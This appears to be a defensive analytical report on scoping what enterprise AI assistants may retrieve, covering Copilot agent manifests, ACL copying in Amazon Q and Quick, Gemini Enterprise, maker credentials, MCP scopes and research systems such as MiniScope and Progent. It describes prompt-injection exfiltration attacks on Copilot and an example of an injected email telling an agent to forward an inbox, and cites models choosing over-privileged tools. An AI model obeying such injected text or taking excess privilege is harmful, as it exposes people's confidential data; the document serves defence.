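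Varonis says the attacker "effectively inherits the victim's access to the organization's data". That is truer of SearchLeak, which let the attacker decide what Copilot should look for, than of EchoLeak, which could expose only what was already in the conversation. In a single attack of either kind, the attacker would probably get only a small part of what the victim could open, and that part could come only from documents in the reachable set.

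Researchers have continued to find such flaws. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* covers another group, which Microsoft has fixed as CVE-2026-24299. On 3 December 2026, Simonovich's *ReLeak* reported three more zero-click attacks that Cato AI Labs had found in Copilot. They could expose confidential data from emails, according to Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real-world use of them, AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports.

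The accounts of EchoLeak and ReLeak mention no victims, and Microsoft has fixed every flaw described here. But the fixes for EchoLeak didn't prevent SearchLeak or ReLeak, so an organisation should expect someone to find another flaw, and it makes sense to limit what that person could steal.

### How much would a scope have limited?

A scope on the HR policy agent would not have protected against EchoLeak or SearchLeak, because both attacked Copilot's own chat or search, which doesn't use the agent's manifest. The case for scope depends on what a similar flaw could do inside an agent.

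Suppose someone finds a similar flaw in declarative agents. The HR agent has only the SharePoint and OneDrive capability, so even without a list of sources it doesn't search the employee's mailbox. A malicious email would reach the agent only if somebody saved it as a file. But documents from outsiders, such as suppliers' proposals and customers' contracts, often end up in SharePoint, and one of those could contain an attacker's text.

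| Scope of the HR policy agent | Items an injected instruction could draw on | Where the attacker's text could be |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 | Any file the employee can open, including suppliers' and customers' documents |
| HR site | 700 | Any file on the HR site, perhaps including job applicants' CVs |
| Policy library | 120 | One of the 120 published policies |

To use the policy library, an attacker has to get text into a document that HR publishes, which is difficult for an outsider if only a few HR staff can edit the library. Even a successful attacker would learn little from the search, since most of the policies are probably in the staff handbook.

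The employee's own messages would still be at risk. Someone who asks a leave-policy agent about maternity pay may be revealing a pregnancy that they haven't announced at work. EchoLeak could expose the chat history as well as the retrieved documents, and restricting the agent's sources doesn't limit what people type. A narrow scope also doesn't stop injected text from changing an answer. An attacker who managed to edit a policy could make the agent tell every employee the wrong amount of leave.

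How much one narrow agent reduces the overall risk depends on how else the employee uses AI. Suppose the employee asks 20 questions a week, 18 in the general chat and two to the HR agent. Suppose also that each question to an assistant that searches everything has a 1 in 1,000 chance of retrieving an attacker's text, and that a question to the scoped agent has almost none. If the questions are independent, the chance of at least one retrieval in n questions is:

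1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

An employee who uses both Copilot and the HR agent sends 1,040 questions a year. If the HR agent is unscoped, the chance is about 65%. Scoping it lowers the chance only to about 61%, because 936 of the questions still search everything. For an employee who has no Copilot licence and uses only the HR agent, scoping lowers the chance from about 10% to almost zero.

The rate of 1 in 1,000 is invented, and a retrieval doesn't always lead to theft. But the comparison shows when the objection about general Copilot chat is strong. Scoping one agent offers little protection against injection if everyone also has an assistant that searches everything. It offers much more if narrow agents are people's only assistants or handle most of the questions.

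### People whose own access is very wide

ad-cloud-sec's *Privileged Accounts and the Claude M365 Connector*, a post on a security blog, looks at what Claude's connector can reach when an administrator signs in. The post argues that delegated access hardly limits anyone with the role of SharePoint Administrator or Global Administrator, because SharePoint gives those roles ways around a site's ordinary list of readers. With the same permission, Sites.Read.All, a standard user's Claude would search the sites they use, while an administrator's could search nearly all the sites in the tenant.

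The post says email works differently. An Exchange administrator can manage mailboxes but doesn't automatically get to read them, so Claude can't read colleagues' mail for that person. Teams falls somewhere in between. The post tentatively says that an administrator's role probably lets them read standard channels in teams they don't belong to. Private channels stay closed to them.

The post explains why SharePoint should behave this way, but gives no test results showing that a search returns such files. A search might leave out a file whose list of readers doesn't include the administrator, even if the administrator could open it directly, because SharePoint trims search results using security information collected during indexing. An organisation can check by signing in with a test administrator account and searching for a distinctive phrase in a file that the account has no ordinary permission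 to read.

The author reported the issue to Anthropic in April 2026. By the author's account, Anthropic replied that such administrators already have this access under Microsoft's permission model, and that the connector only reflects it. Petri makes the same objection about oversharing, and ad-cloud-sec accepts that it is "technically defensible".

According to the post, the effort needed to read someone else's files used to be a safeguard. An administrator had to use special tools, which left clear traces in the logs. With Claude, an administrator can ask a question, and the log shows a connector request that looks like any employee's search. The post offers no evidence of how often administrators would do this out of curiosity, but however often it happened, an investigator would have trouble telling these searches from ordinary ones.

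Nobody needs an administrator's role to have very wide access. A finance director or a long-serving project manager may get it through ordinary permissions. A scope protects all these people in the same way, because the reachable set can't contain more items than the scope itself:

|P(u) ∩ S(a)| ≤ |S(a)|

With invented numbers, and assuming that ad-cloud-sec is right about administrators, the difference looks like this:

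| Person asking the HR policy agent | Reachable set with no list | Reachable set with the policy library |
|---|---|---|
| New starter | 300 | 120 |
| Employee in the running example | 40,000 | 120 |
| Finance director | 150,000 | 120 |
| SharePoint administrator | 2,000,000 | 120 |

Without a list, an injected instruction could draw on two million items when the administrator asks about leave, even if the builder found nothing worrying in testing.

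Anthropic offers no way to limit Claude's connector by site, so scope can't solve the problem there. ad-cloud-sec recommends allowing only standard accounts to use the connector. Organisations can also limit how long people have such wide access. For example, Microsoft suggests granting the SharePoint and Global Administrator roles only for approved business hours instead of permanently.

### Narrowing the agent or repairing the permissions

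Fixing permissions helps in every tool a person uses, but it should not remove access their job requires. Narrowing an agent's scope can exclude even files the person is entitled to read, though only in that agent.

| Harm | Does a narrower agent scope reduce it? | Do repaired permissions reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| The HR agent brings up an overshared salary file from another site | Yes | Yes |
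| The HR agent brings up an overshared file from one of its listed sources | No | Yes |
| An employee finds an overshared file through general chat or ordinary search | No | Yes |
| The HR manager's draft to all staff includes payroll data that she may read | Yes | No |
| An injected instruction in the HR agent draws on files that the user needs for other work | Yes | No |
| An injected instruction in general chat draws on the user's files | No | Only for files the user shouldn't have been able to open |
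| An attacker who has stolen an employee's password searches for confidential files | No | Only for files the employee shouldn't have been able to open |

The last row comes from Microsoft's warning that someone who takes over an account can use AI to explore every document the account can reach. The attacker can choose the broadest tool available, so the HR agent's narrow scope offers no protection.

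Petri is therefore right that the remedy for many of the most visible failures is better permissions. If a company gives all its staff Copilot and leaves salary files open to everyone, scoping its agents will hardly help until it restricts access to those files. But correcting every permission would not prevent the harms in the fourth and fifth rows.

Oversharing can also return after permissions are fixed. Microsoft warns that this happens as people create new files, join groups and send more links, and it recommends repeated checks. If a colleague later shares a folder of disciplinary records with the whole company by accident, an unscoped HR agent can use those records once the search index has updated, but an agent limited to the policy library can't, even if nobody notices the mistake.

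## What happens when the user's own permissions are not checked?

If the user's own permissions are not checked, anyone who can use the assistant can retrieve everything it searches, including files they couldn't otherwise open. In the earlier notation, the reachable set is all of S(a).

When an assistant doesn't check the user's own permissions, it may answer from a file for someone the file's owner excluded, even if the owner set every permission correctly. This is worse than oversharing, where somebody has at least given people access to the file.

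Suppose 500 people use an assistant whose index holds 10,000 documents. Everyone may open 9,800 of them. The other 200 concern planned redundancies, and only five people may open those. If no agent scope narrows the search, the result depends on whether the assistant applies the documents' ACLs:

| | With ACLs | Without ACLs |
|---|---|---|
| People who can retrieve the 200 documents | 5 | 500 |
| Documents that each of the other 495 people can retrieve | 9,800 | 10,000 |
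| Chance that a stolen account, picked at random, can retrieve the 200 | 1% | 100% |

Without ACLs, 495 people each gain access to 200 documents, which makes 99,000 combinations of person and document that nobody approved.

Leaving out the list of sources therefore matters much more here, because only the scope and the list of people who may use the agent can keep the redundancy documents from the whole company. An agent that searches only the 120 published HR policies couldn't reveal them to anyone, even with no ACLs.

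### How an index copies permissions

If an assistant searches a copy of the company's documents, it usually needs a copy of their permissions too. Amazon Q Business, a workplace assistant from Amazon's cloud division AWS, is a typical example. AWS's *Data source connector concepts* describes the process:

1. The connector copies each document from the source, such as a SharePoint site.
2. It copies the document's ACL, which contains users' email addresses and the names of groups.
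3. It collects the source's own user and group names, and Q Business matches them to the identities people use to sign in.
4. When someone asks a question, Q Business compares their identity with the stored ACLs and answers only from documents they may open.

The copy has to reflect the source's own rules. In Confluence, a page normally has the same readers as its space, but somebody can restrict the page to certain people, and the pages beneath it inherit that restriction. The connector collects the permissions at each of these levels, according to AWS's *How Amazon Q Business connector crawls Confluence (Cloud) ACLs*.

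Q Business filters on copied permissions, so a permission change in the source has no effect until the connector next synchronises. Suppose one of the five people moves to another team, and HR removes their access at 9 a.m. on Monday. If the connector runs at midnight, that person can get answers from the redundancy documents for another 15 hours.

Administrators can set Q Business to synchronise hourly, daily, weekly, monthly or only on demand. If changes are equally likely at any time, the average delay before a sync picks one up is half the interval, which is 12 hours on a daily schedule and about 15 days on a monthly one. If the connector synchronises only on demand, the delay lasts until someone runs it.

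People who have just gained access have to wait as well, though they are more likely to report the problem.

Matching people by email address adds another risk. AWS is moving Q Business customers to its Amazon Quick assistant. In Quick, a new employee who is given a former colleague's address may briefly have access to that colleague's documents, according to AWS's *Best practices for managing ACLs in knowledge bases*. This can happen if the colleague never used Quick's chat and the company reassigns the address before the next permission update. If the colleague did use the chat, Quick blocks the reassigned address from ACL-protected content.

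Microsoft's synced connectors for Copilot had a similar delay. According to Microsoft's *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025), they updated permissions only when they reread the whole source, which most connectors did once a day by default. Microsoft has since introduced more frequent permission updates, with general release in July 2026.

Microsoft raised the same problem in a May 2026 comparison of how Copilot and three competing assistants read SharePoint files. It noted that the synced connectors for ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise used permissions "as of the last sync", and warned of a "stale permissions window". Microsoft sells one of the assistants it compared, and it didn't report how long the window lasted. OpenAI has withdrawn its SharePoint sync, so the warning doesn't apply to ChatGPT's live access. At the time, Microsoft's own connectors to outside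 systems were only just starting to update permissions more than once a day.

A product can avoid most of the delay by checking permissions with the source each time someone asks a question. AWS's *Document-level access controls* explains how Quick does this for Confluence when an administrator has turned ACLs on. Quick first uses its copy of the ACLs to choose candidate documents, then checks with Confluence that the person can still open each one. The person has to sign in to Confluence, and if Confluence doesn't respond, Quick shows an error instead of relying on the copied permissions. Someone who has just gained access may still have to wait, because the copied ACLs used in the first step may be out of date.

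Quick applies permission changes for files in S3, Amazon's storage service, only when it next synchronises, which it does every 24 hours by default. An administrator who needs to revoke access urgently can start a synchronisation manually.

Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a more advanced tool than Agent Builder, can also check users' permissions live. According to Microsoft, it copies articles from services such as Confluence and Zendesk but not their permissions, and it checks the current user's access with the source at every query. The copied text may still be out of date.

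### When a document has no ACL

Amazon Q Business copies documents' access control lists (ACLs) by default, but it treats documents indexed without ACLs as public. Those documents are open to anyone who can use the company's Q Business application, according to *Enable or disable ACL crawling safely in Amazon Q Business*, an article by AWS staff reposted by HKU SPACE, the University of Hong Kong's continuing-education school.

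Administrators sometimes have good reasons to turn ACLs off. If all staff may already read a site of HR policies, copying its permissions adds work without changing who can read it. People's sign-in names may also not match their names in the source, for instance after a merger. Q Business then can't find them in the ACLs, so they get no answers even from documents they are allowed to read.

When names don't match, turning off ACLs would end the complaints, but it would also open every document in that source to every user of the application. AWS mentions the option in its troubleshooting advice on missing answers, although an administrator has to delete and recreate the data source to use it. The HKU SPACE article recommends that companies block the option except in approved cases, and suggests alternatives such as a separate application for a small group.

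Q Business has the same default for S3. An administrator can write a file that lists who may read each folder, but all users can read any folder missing from that file, according to AWS's *Amazon Q Business availability change*. If the administrator forgets to list the redundancy folder, every user can read it.

AWS closed Q Business to new customers on 31 July 2026, though it still supports existing ones. Quick has the opposite rule for S3, leaving out any document without an ACL entry if the knowledge base (Quick's term for a body of indexed content) has ACLs turned on. AWS announced this in April in *Amazon Quick now supports document-level access controls for ACL support for S3* (2026).

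Suppose the administrator writes ACLs for 190 of the redundancy documents but forgets a folder holding the other ten. All 500 people could retrieve those ten in Q Business, while nobody could in Quick, including the five who need them. Those five would probably notice that the documents were missing. The administrator could also find them in Quick's synchronisation report, which lists the documents Quick left out because of ACLs, according to HKU SPACE's *Restrict access to sensitive documents in your Amazon Quick knowledge bases*, another repost from AWS. Quick's rule is the kind of fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

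However, the rule protects documents only if somebody has turned ACLs on. Quick's API does this through an optional setting, `isACLEnabled`. AWS's *AccessControlConfiguration* warns that developers must also turn on ACL copying in the connector, because neither setting gives full protection alone.

Someone with access to the same S3 storage could also create a second knowledge base from it with ACLs off, unless the company restricts who may use that storage. Quick Research, a tool for longer investigations, can't use knowledge bases that have ACLs, so AWS itself tells customers to create a separate knowledge base without ACLs for any documents they need there.

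Moving from Q Business to Quick can remove protection too. A customer can connect an existing Q Business index to Quick without rebuilding it. If both products use AWS's IAM Identity Center to sign people in, only people who already had access to the index can access it in Quick. With other sign-in methods, every Quick user automatically gets access, and AWS warns that the index loses its distinctions between users and groups. For the company in the example, this could raise the number of people who can retrieve the redundancy documents from five to 500. AWS's remedy is to divide the content into separate knowledge bases and share each one only with the right groups.

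Google's assistant for companies, Gemini Enterprise, needs more work from the customer for some sources. Its connectors copy ACLs along with the data, according to Dooskin (2026), in *Architecting Gemini Enterprise for Regulated Industries*, a post by a member of Google's staff. But for files in Cloud Storage and tables in BigQuery, Google's database for large-scale analysis, the customer has to supply the ACLs. Google Cloud's *Configure access controls for custom data sources* requires the customer to turn on access control for the data store, by ticking a box or setting `aclEnabled` to true, and to list the readers of each item in a field called `acl_info`:

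```json
{
  "id": "redundancy-plan",
  "jsonData": "{\"title\": \"Redundancy plan\"}",
  "acl_info": {
    "readers": [
      { "principals": [ { "group_id": "redundancy-team" } ] }
    ]
  }
}
```

In *BigQuery table in Gemini Enterprise is fully accessible despite no access permissions*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer without this setup reports giving a test user only the role needed to open the Gemini Enterprise app. The test user couldn't open a certain table in BigQuery but could get its full contents through the app.

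Another forum member explained that the app reads BigQuery through a *service account*, an identity that belongs to software instead of a person. BigQuery checks whether the service account may read the table but doesn't check the test user's permissions. This is one customer's report, but it is consistent with Google's instructions, which would be unnecessary if the app applied BigQuery's permissions by itself.

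The customer had expected the product to work straight away and objected to adding a column listing readers to every table. The column would need updating whenever somebody joined, and some of the tables were continuous copies of other databases. The forum member suggested creating a restricted view of each of these copied tables for Gemini to read, which would not disrupt the copying.

Microsoft's synced connectors also let an administrator open content to all staff, by making a connection "Visible to everyone" instead of limiting it to "Only people with access to this data source". Microsoft warns that choosing "Everyone" by mistake can expose sensitive content.

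| Product and source | Who can retrieve a document with no ACL applied |
|---|---|
| Q Business | Everyone who can use the application |
| Quick, S3 with ACLs on | Nobody |
| Quick, S3 with ACLs off | Everyone who can use the knowledge base |
| Gemini Enterprise, BigQuery without access control | Everyone who can use the app, going by one customer's report |
| Copilot connection set to "Visible to everyone" | Everyone in the organisation |

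Correcting a wrong choice often means starting again. Administrators can't edit the access setting of an existing Copilot connection, so they have to delete the connection and create a new one. In Quick, the choice is permanent for each knowledge base. Google Cloud's *Set up data source access control* describes the same restriction in Google's related product Agent Search, where customers must choose access control when they create a data store. In Q Business, however, an administrator can turn ACLs on later for a source created without them, and the ACLs take effect after the next synchronisation.

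### Files uploaded to an agent

A builder using Microsoft's Agent Builder can upload up to 20 files from their own device, and the files become part of the agent. Anyone with access to the agent can then get the information in them. If the builder links to the same files in SharePoint instead, the agent applies each user's permissions.

Suppose an HR manager uploads a spreadsheet of disciplinary cases to check one answer, then shares the agent with all 500 employees at the company. They can all now get answers from the spreadsheet, even if only the manager has permission to open the original. Changing the permissions on the original probably wouldn't help, because the agent has its own copy. The manager would have to remove the file from the agent.

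Sensitivity labels offer some protection. If a file's label doesn't give an employee the right to extract its content, that employee can't use the agent at all. The agent's embedded content takes the highest-priority label among its files, or the organisation's default label if that ranks higher. An unlabelled spreadsheet gets no such protection unless the organisation has a suitable default. Microsoft also says that Information Barriers, which companies use to keep certain groups of staff apart, such as a bank's traders and its deal advisers, don't work on these files.

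Copilot Studio can make uploaded files available even more widely, because makers can share them with people who haven't signed in. An agent on a public website could therefore reveal them to outsiders. The upload menu also offers SharePoint and OneDrive, and files added that way keep a link to the source. For SharePoint files, Copilot Studio checks the current user's permissions there at each question. Whether a file keeps its permissions can therefore depend on which menu option the maker chose.

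### Agents that use someone else's access

An agent can also search with the access of the person who built it. In Copilot Studio, a maker can give an agent tools that connect to other services, and can choose whether each tool uses the maker's credentials or those of the person asking. With the maker's credentials, the maker's permissions, P(m), replace the user's:

reachable set = P(m) ∩ S(a)

If one of the five people in the redundancy example connects a file-search tool this way, everyone who uses the agent can use that person's access to search the 200 documents. That person might not notice anything wrong in testing, since the agent shows them only what they can already open.

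By default, Copilot Studio lets makers choose between their own credentials and the user's. Administrators can block makers' credentials for an environment (a separate space in which people build and run agents) or a group of environments. In the notice that itelio reposted, Microsoft gave 25 August 2026 as the general release date for this control and said it would be off by default. Once an administrator turns it on, every tool in the affected agents requires the user's credentials, and Microsoft says this also rules out stored credentials such as API keys.

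Requiring a user to sign in can break agents that run on a schedule or in the background, because nobody is present to do it. An agent that posts a weekly summary of support tickets, for instance, needs its own identity. It has no user permissions, P(u), to apply when it searches, so whoever sets it up has to consider who will read the summary. If it posts to a channel with 500 members, all of them can see what it found.

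In Copilot Studio, a maker's credentials affect tools but not SharePoint sources added as knowledge, which the agent searches with the signed-in user's permissions. If the maker chooses "No authentication", the agent retrieves nothing from SharePoint, according to Microsoft. So a public agent can reveal an uploaded file to a stranger, but it can't search the company's SharePoint sites for that person.

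Application permissions can expose far more. If a developer builds an assistant with the application version of Files.Read.All, and neither limits its scope nor checks each user's permissions, anyone who can use the assistant can search every file in the organisation. For such an assistant, "all sources in the organization" would be literally true. Microsoft's description of the credentials control in Copilot Studio doesn't mention application permissions, so administrators shouldn't assume that it blocks tools that use them.

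A developer can restore trimming by telling the search service who is asking. Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for building AI applications, can filter results based on the user identity the application sends, but it can't verify that identity. AWS's *Document-level access controls* for Bedrock warns that "ACL awareness is not authorization". If the application accepted any email address typed into a form, an employee could enter the address of one of the five people and get answers from the redundancy documents. To prevent this, the application has to make people sign in and take their identity from the sign-in.

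## How should the scope of retrieval be written?

A builder should have to write down what an agent may search, even if the answer is "everything", and the product should refuse to run the agent until they do. Six rules would prevent most of the failures that come from missing, empty or faulty scopes:

| Rule | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| A capability without a scope is invalid | A developer forgets the list of sites, and the agent can search everything the user may open |
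| "Everything" is a value that somebody writes | A reviewer can't tell whether the developer chose a wide scope or forgot to set one |
| An empty list allows nothing | Somebody deletes the last site on a list and opens every site by doing so |
| An invalid filter returns an error | A missing quotation mark removes the limit, as in Microsoft's Retrieval API |
| A scope narrows the user's permissions and never replaces them | An agent that runs on its builder's access shows confidential files to everyone who uses it |
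| The retrieval service enforces the scope, not the prompt | The model misjudges which documents an instruction covers |

Requiring a scope, making builders write "everything" when they mean it, and having an empty list retrieve nothing all apply Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Amazon Quick does something similar when it leaves out S3 documents that have no ACL entry. But nobody seems to have tested these rules on builders, so the case for them rests on reasoning and on what developers do in other software. An experiment could give some builders a required scope field and others an optional one, then compare the agents they publish.

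The case for rejecting invalid filters is stronger, because Microsoft itself documents the failure, though not how often it happens. Rejecting a filter stops the agent from answering until someone repairs the filter. For an agent that answers questions about leave, that is a smaller problem than searching the payroll files.

If a scope can only narrow, the reachable set stays inside P(u) whatever the builder writes. An agent that runs in the background has no user, so it needs a substitute for P(u). One that posts to a channel could use only items that every member of the channel, u₁ to uₙ, may open:

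reachable set = S(a) ∩ P(u₁) ∩ … ∩ P(uₙ)

In a channel of 500 people, this might leave little to retrieve besides published policies, but nobody would learn anything from the agent that they couldn't read for themselves.

Enforcing scope outside the prompt has the most direct evidence. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 models in 544 scenarios, in which six models chose a tool with more privilege than the job needed over 30% of the time. This suggests that models don't keep to least privilege by themselves, although choosing a tool isn't the same as choosing a site to search. Developers can't rely on agent frameworks to enforce it either. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several and found that they control which tools an agent has, but don't by default check whether each call is authorised.

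### A schema with no silent default

This fragment of JSON Schema replaces Microsoft's two optional SharePoint arrays with one required field, `scope`. The field takes either a list of addresses or the word `all`:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "name": { "enum": ["OneDriveAndSharePoint"] },
    "scope": {
      "oneOf": [
        { "enum": ["all"] },
        {
          "type": "array",
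          "items": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
              "url": { "type": "string", "minLength": 1 }
            },
            "required": ["url"],
            "additionalProperties": false
          }
        }
      ]
    }
  },
  "required": ["name", "scope"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

For the employee in the running example, four inputs give these results:

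| Input | Value of `scope` | Validator | Items the agent can retrieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | No such field | Rejects | None, because the agent can't run |
| Empty | `[]` | Accepts | 0 |
| Listed | `[{"url": "https://contoso.sharepoint.com/sites/HR/Policies"}]` | Accepts | 120 |
| All | `"all"` | Accepts | 40,000 |

The fragment also rejects an entry if its address is missing or empty, or if a field name is misspelt. It uses only keywords from draft-04 of JSON Schema, so an older validator would apply all of these checks, whereas it might skip `const` and `propertyNames` in Microsoft's schema.

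A schema can only accept or reject a manifest, so whoever writes the search service has to ensure that an empty list means no sources are searched. This is easy to get wrong. In Python, for example, an empty list counts as false, so code that begins `if sources:` skips the filter when the list is empty and searches everything. The code should instead check whether the value is `all`, and apply the list in every other case.

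Rejecting empty lists would be equally safe, and Microsoft's schema already does so for SharePoint. Accepting them has a small advantage when a script builds the manifest from a spreadsheet. If the spreadsheet has no rows, the agent will find nothing, and its users will soon report the problem.

The schema can't detect a scope that is too wide. It accepts `https://contoso.sharepoint.com/sites`, which may cover every site in the company. A publishing tool could help builders catch some of these mistakes by showing them how many items the scope covers for their own account.

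### Choosing the scope for the HR policy agent

Even with a required field, the builder still has to decide what to put in it. For the HR policy agent, the work might go like this:

1. List the questions. The builder collects 80 real questions from the HR team's mailbox, removes the names, and sets 50 aside for testing.
2. Find the documents. Someone in HR says which document answers each of the other 30. Nearly all the answers are in the 120 published policies, but the form for claiming parental pay turns out to be on the payroll team's site.
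3. Choose the smallest stable container, meaning one whose address and purpose are unlikely to change. The HR site is too wide, at 700 items. A list of 120 files would go out of date with the next new policy. The policy library holds exactly those 120 documents and will include new ones automatically, so the builder lists the library and adds the payroll form as a single file.
4. Test for missed answers. The builder asks the 50 questions set aside earlier and checks whether the agent finds the right document for each.
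5. Set an owner and a review date.

Microsoft's manifest allows this combination. If the policies are scattered around the HR site, the team should first move them into their own library. The people who can add files to that library can then widen what the agent reads, so HR should keep that group small.

If the agent finds the right document for all 50 test questions, that doesn't prove it will never miss one. With no misses in n questions, the highest miss rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is:

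1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 50 questions, this is about 6%, provided they resemble the ones people will ask. When the agent misses an answer, the builder should add the document that contains it, not the whole site.

The builder should also test the limit by putting an unusual phrase in a file outside the library, waiting for the index to update, and asking the agent about the phrase from an account that can open the file. If the agent finds it, the scope isn't working.

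The best owner is probably whoever publishes the policies, because that person will know when the library moves, whereas a developer may leave or forget the agent. Version 1.7 of the manifest has no field for an owner or a review date, so the team has to record both elsewhere. Review matters because a scope that was right in January can be wrong by June. *CreepScope* (2026), which studies access that agents keep after using it, distinguishes authorising each call correctly from keeping least privilege over an agent's lifetime.

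Each step follows from how these products behave, but nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure or measured how often reviews should happen.

### Letting users switch sources off

A scope in a manifest is the same for every question. Copilot's `user_overrides` setting lets each user narrow it further during a chat. A developer could add this to an HR agent that also searches email:

```json
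"user_overrides": [
  {
    "path": "$.capabilities[?(@.name == 'Email')]",
    "allowed_actions": ["remove"]
  }
]
```

The `path` selects a capability by name, and `remove`, the only action Microsoft supports, gives the user a switch for it. An employee can turn email off before asking about maternity pay, so the agent doesn't bring in messages about a pregnancy. The switch can't add a source that isn't in the manifest.

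It is a coarse control, though, since it can't limit the agent to one email folder, and a developer who includes connectors can't choose which of them get a switch. It also relies on people thinking about sources before each question, which most people probably won't do.

### The Model Context Protocol's minimal scopes

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a program starts with little access and gets more when a task needs it. MCP uses "scope" in the OAuth sense, to mean a named kind of access such as `files:read`. Such a scope usually limits what a program may do more than where it may look, so a program with `files:read` might still read every file the user can open. A server's developer could define a narrower scope, such as `hr-policies:read`.

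Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a program can obtain access in stages. When the program first contacts a server without permission, the server refuses and should specify the scope required, such as `files:read`. The program asks the user to approve that scope. If it later tries to change a file, the server returns the error `insufficient_scope` and specifies `files:write`. The program can then request the extra access, which is called step-up authorisation.

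One fallback rule in the Model Context Protocol resembles the wide defaults in knowledge connectors. If the server's first refusal doesn't specify a scope, the program requests every scope in the server's published list, `scopes_supported`. This is safe if the list is short, and under the protocol it should contain only the scopes that basic functions need. But if the developer publishes every scope and specifies none in the refusal, the program will request them all.

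The Model Context Protocol security guidance defends the fallback, arguing that a general-purpose program usually doesn't know enough about a service to choose, so the user and the authorisation server should decide. It also lists publishing every scope and using wildcard scopes such as `*` and `all` as common mistakes. The criticism of wildcards applies only partly to the `all` in the schema above, because a builder has to write it for one agent and the user's permissions still limit access. The guidance also warns servers not to rely on the scopes named in a program's access token without doing their own checks.

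Step-up authorisation tends to make access grow. When a program asks for more access, it should also re-request its earlier scopes so that it doesn't lose them. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the protocol, presents this as support for long tasks that need new privileges as they proceed. This is convenient, but an agent that needed `files:write` once in March may still have it in September unless somebody sets an end date.

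If scopes start narrow, the software also needs to let users widen them during a session. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user of the code editor Cursor reports that it offered no way to approve an extra scope mid-session, so the user had to log out completely and start again. Developers who get such complaints may well request every scope at the start.

### Research on permissions for a single task

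Researchers have gone further and built systems that work out permissions for each task.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start an agent with no permissions. The agent submits a plan of the calls it wants to make, and a solver finds the cheapest set of OAuth scopes that permits them all. It does this by minimising

Σ cost(v) · x(v)

where x(v) is 1 if the system requests scope v and 0 otherwise, and cost(v) is the number of operations that v allows. Every call in the plan must have at least one chosen scope that permits it.

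Choosing the narrowest scope for each call doesn't always minimise the total access granted. Suppose a task needs two operations. One scope allows the first and an unneeded operation, another allows the second and a different unneeded operation, and a third allows both needed operations and one unneeded one. The first two scopes together allow four operations, while the third allows only three.

The user then approves the chosen scopes once, for the session or permanently. MiniScope checks every call against what the user approved and keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent.

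Zhu and colleagues tested it with synthetic requests based on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Outlook. It made requests take 1–6% longer. Instead, asking a language model to choose the permissions cost about $0.063 more for each request that spanned several applications. Commercial models from 2025 chose the best set of permissions only 70–83% of the time. In simulations of three months of Gmail use, 18–60% of requests needed the user's confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. The evaluation didn't measure attacks or task success.

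The same solver found six connector configurations in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Notion connector requested permissions covering 32 operations when 13 would have been enough. Claude's connectors for Gmail and Google Calendar requested no extra permissions.

The smallest set isn't always unique. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope uses its cost model to choose in such cases and doesn't discuss whether the best answer is unique. The choice of cost model matters for retrieval too. A folder of 50 disciplinary records is smaller than a library of 120 policies, but it isn't the safer scope.

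*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits which tools an agent can call and the details of each call. A language model drafts a policy from the user's request, and ordinary code checks every call against it. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy lets the agent search only for that email. The email asks the agent to post a summary of recent messages to Slack, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack.

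A logic solver then works out whether the new policy would permit anything the old one didn't. If it wouldn't, the change takes effect automatically. If it would, somebody has to approve it. Between approvals the set of permitted calls, A(P), can therefore only shrink or stay the same:

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

If a malicious message tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent needs a new permission to send email, and the approver can refuse it.

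Shi and colleagues measured how often injected instructions succeeded on two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and ASB:

| | AgentDojo | ASB |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded without Progent | 39.9% | 70.3% |
| Attacks that succeeded with Progent | 1.0% | 3.9% |

The agents completed about as many of their ordinary tasks as before. For these figures, the researchers assumed a careless user who approves every expansion. On AgentDojo, the first policy without updates reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. Human review reduced them to zero, but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

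The AgentDojo result is weaker evidence about reading than about acting, because Shi and colleagues allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools throughout that test. Progent also doesn't address attacks that only change the agent's answer. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the same criticism. It adds that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that malicious tool results may cause a policy update to loosen the limits. Progent's approval step guards against this only if the approver notices the problem.

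Progent could restrict a SharePoint search more narrowly than MiniScope could. MiniScope chooses among the permissions a service offers, and the search that ChatGPT and Claude rely on needs Sites.Read.All, so MiniScope would have no narrower permission to choose. Progent's rules can restrict the values in a call, so a policy could allow a search only if its path is the HR policy library. This would work much like writing a new scoping array for each question, although neither system's evaluation included a search of company documents.

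Newer designs set the limit at different times. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, which fixes an upper limit on an agent's authority for a coding task before the model reads any files or tool output that could contain an attacker's text. If the agent delegates work, the second agent's authority must fall within that limit. An assistant could similarly choose its sources based only on the user's question, before it retrieves any documents.

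In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes a version for companies. Each role has a limit on its access, a classifier predicts what access the current task needs, and company policy forbids certain combinations of access. The dataset Noyan provides for work on the idea is synthetic, so the idea's value in a real company is still unknown.

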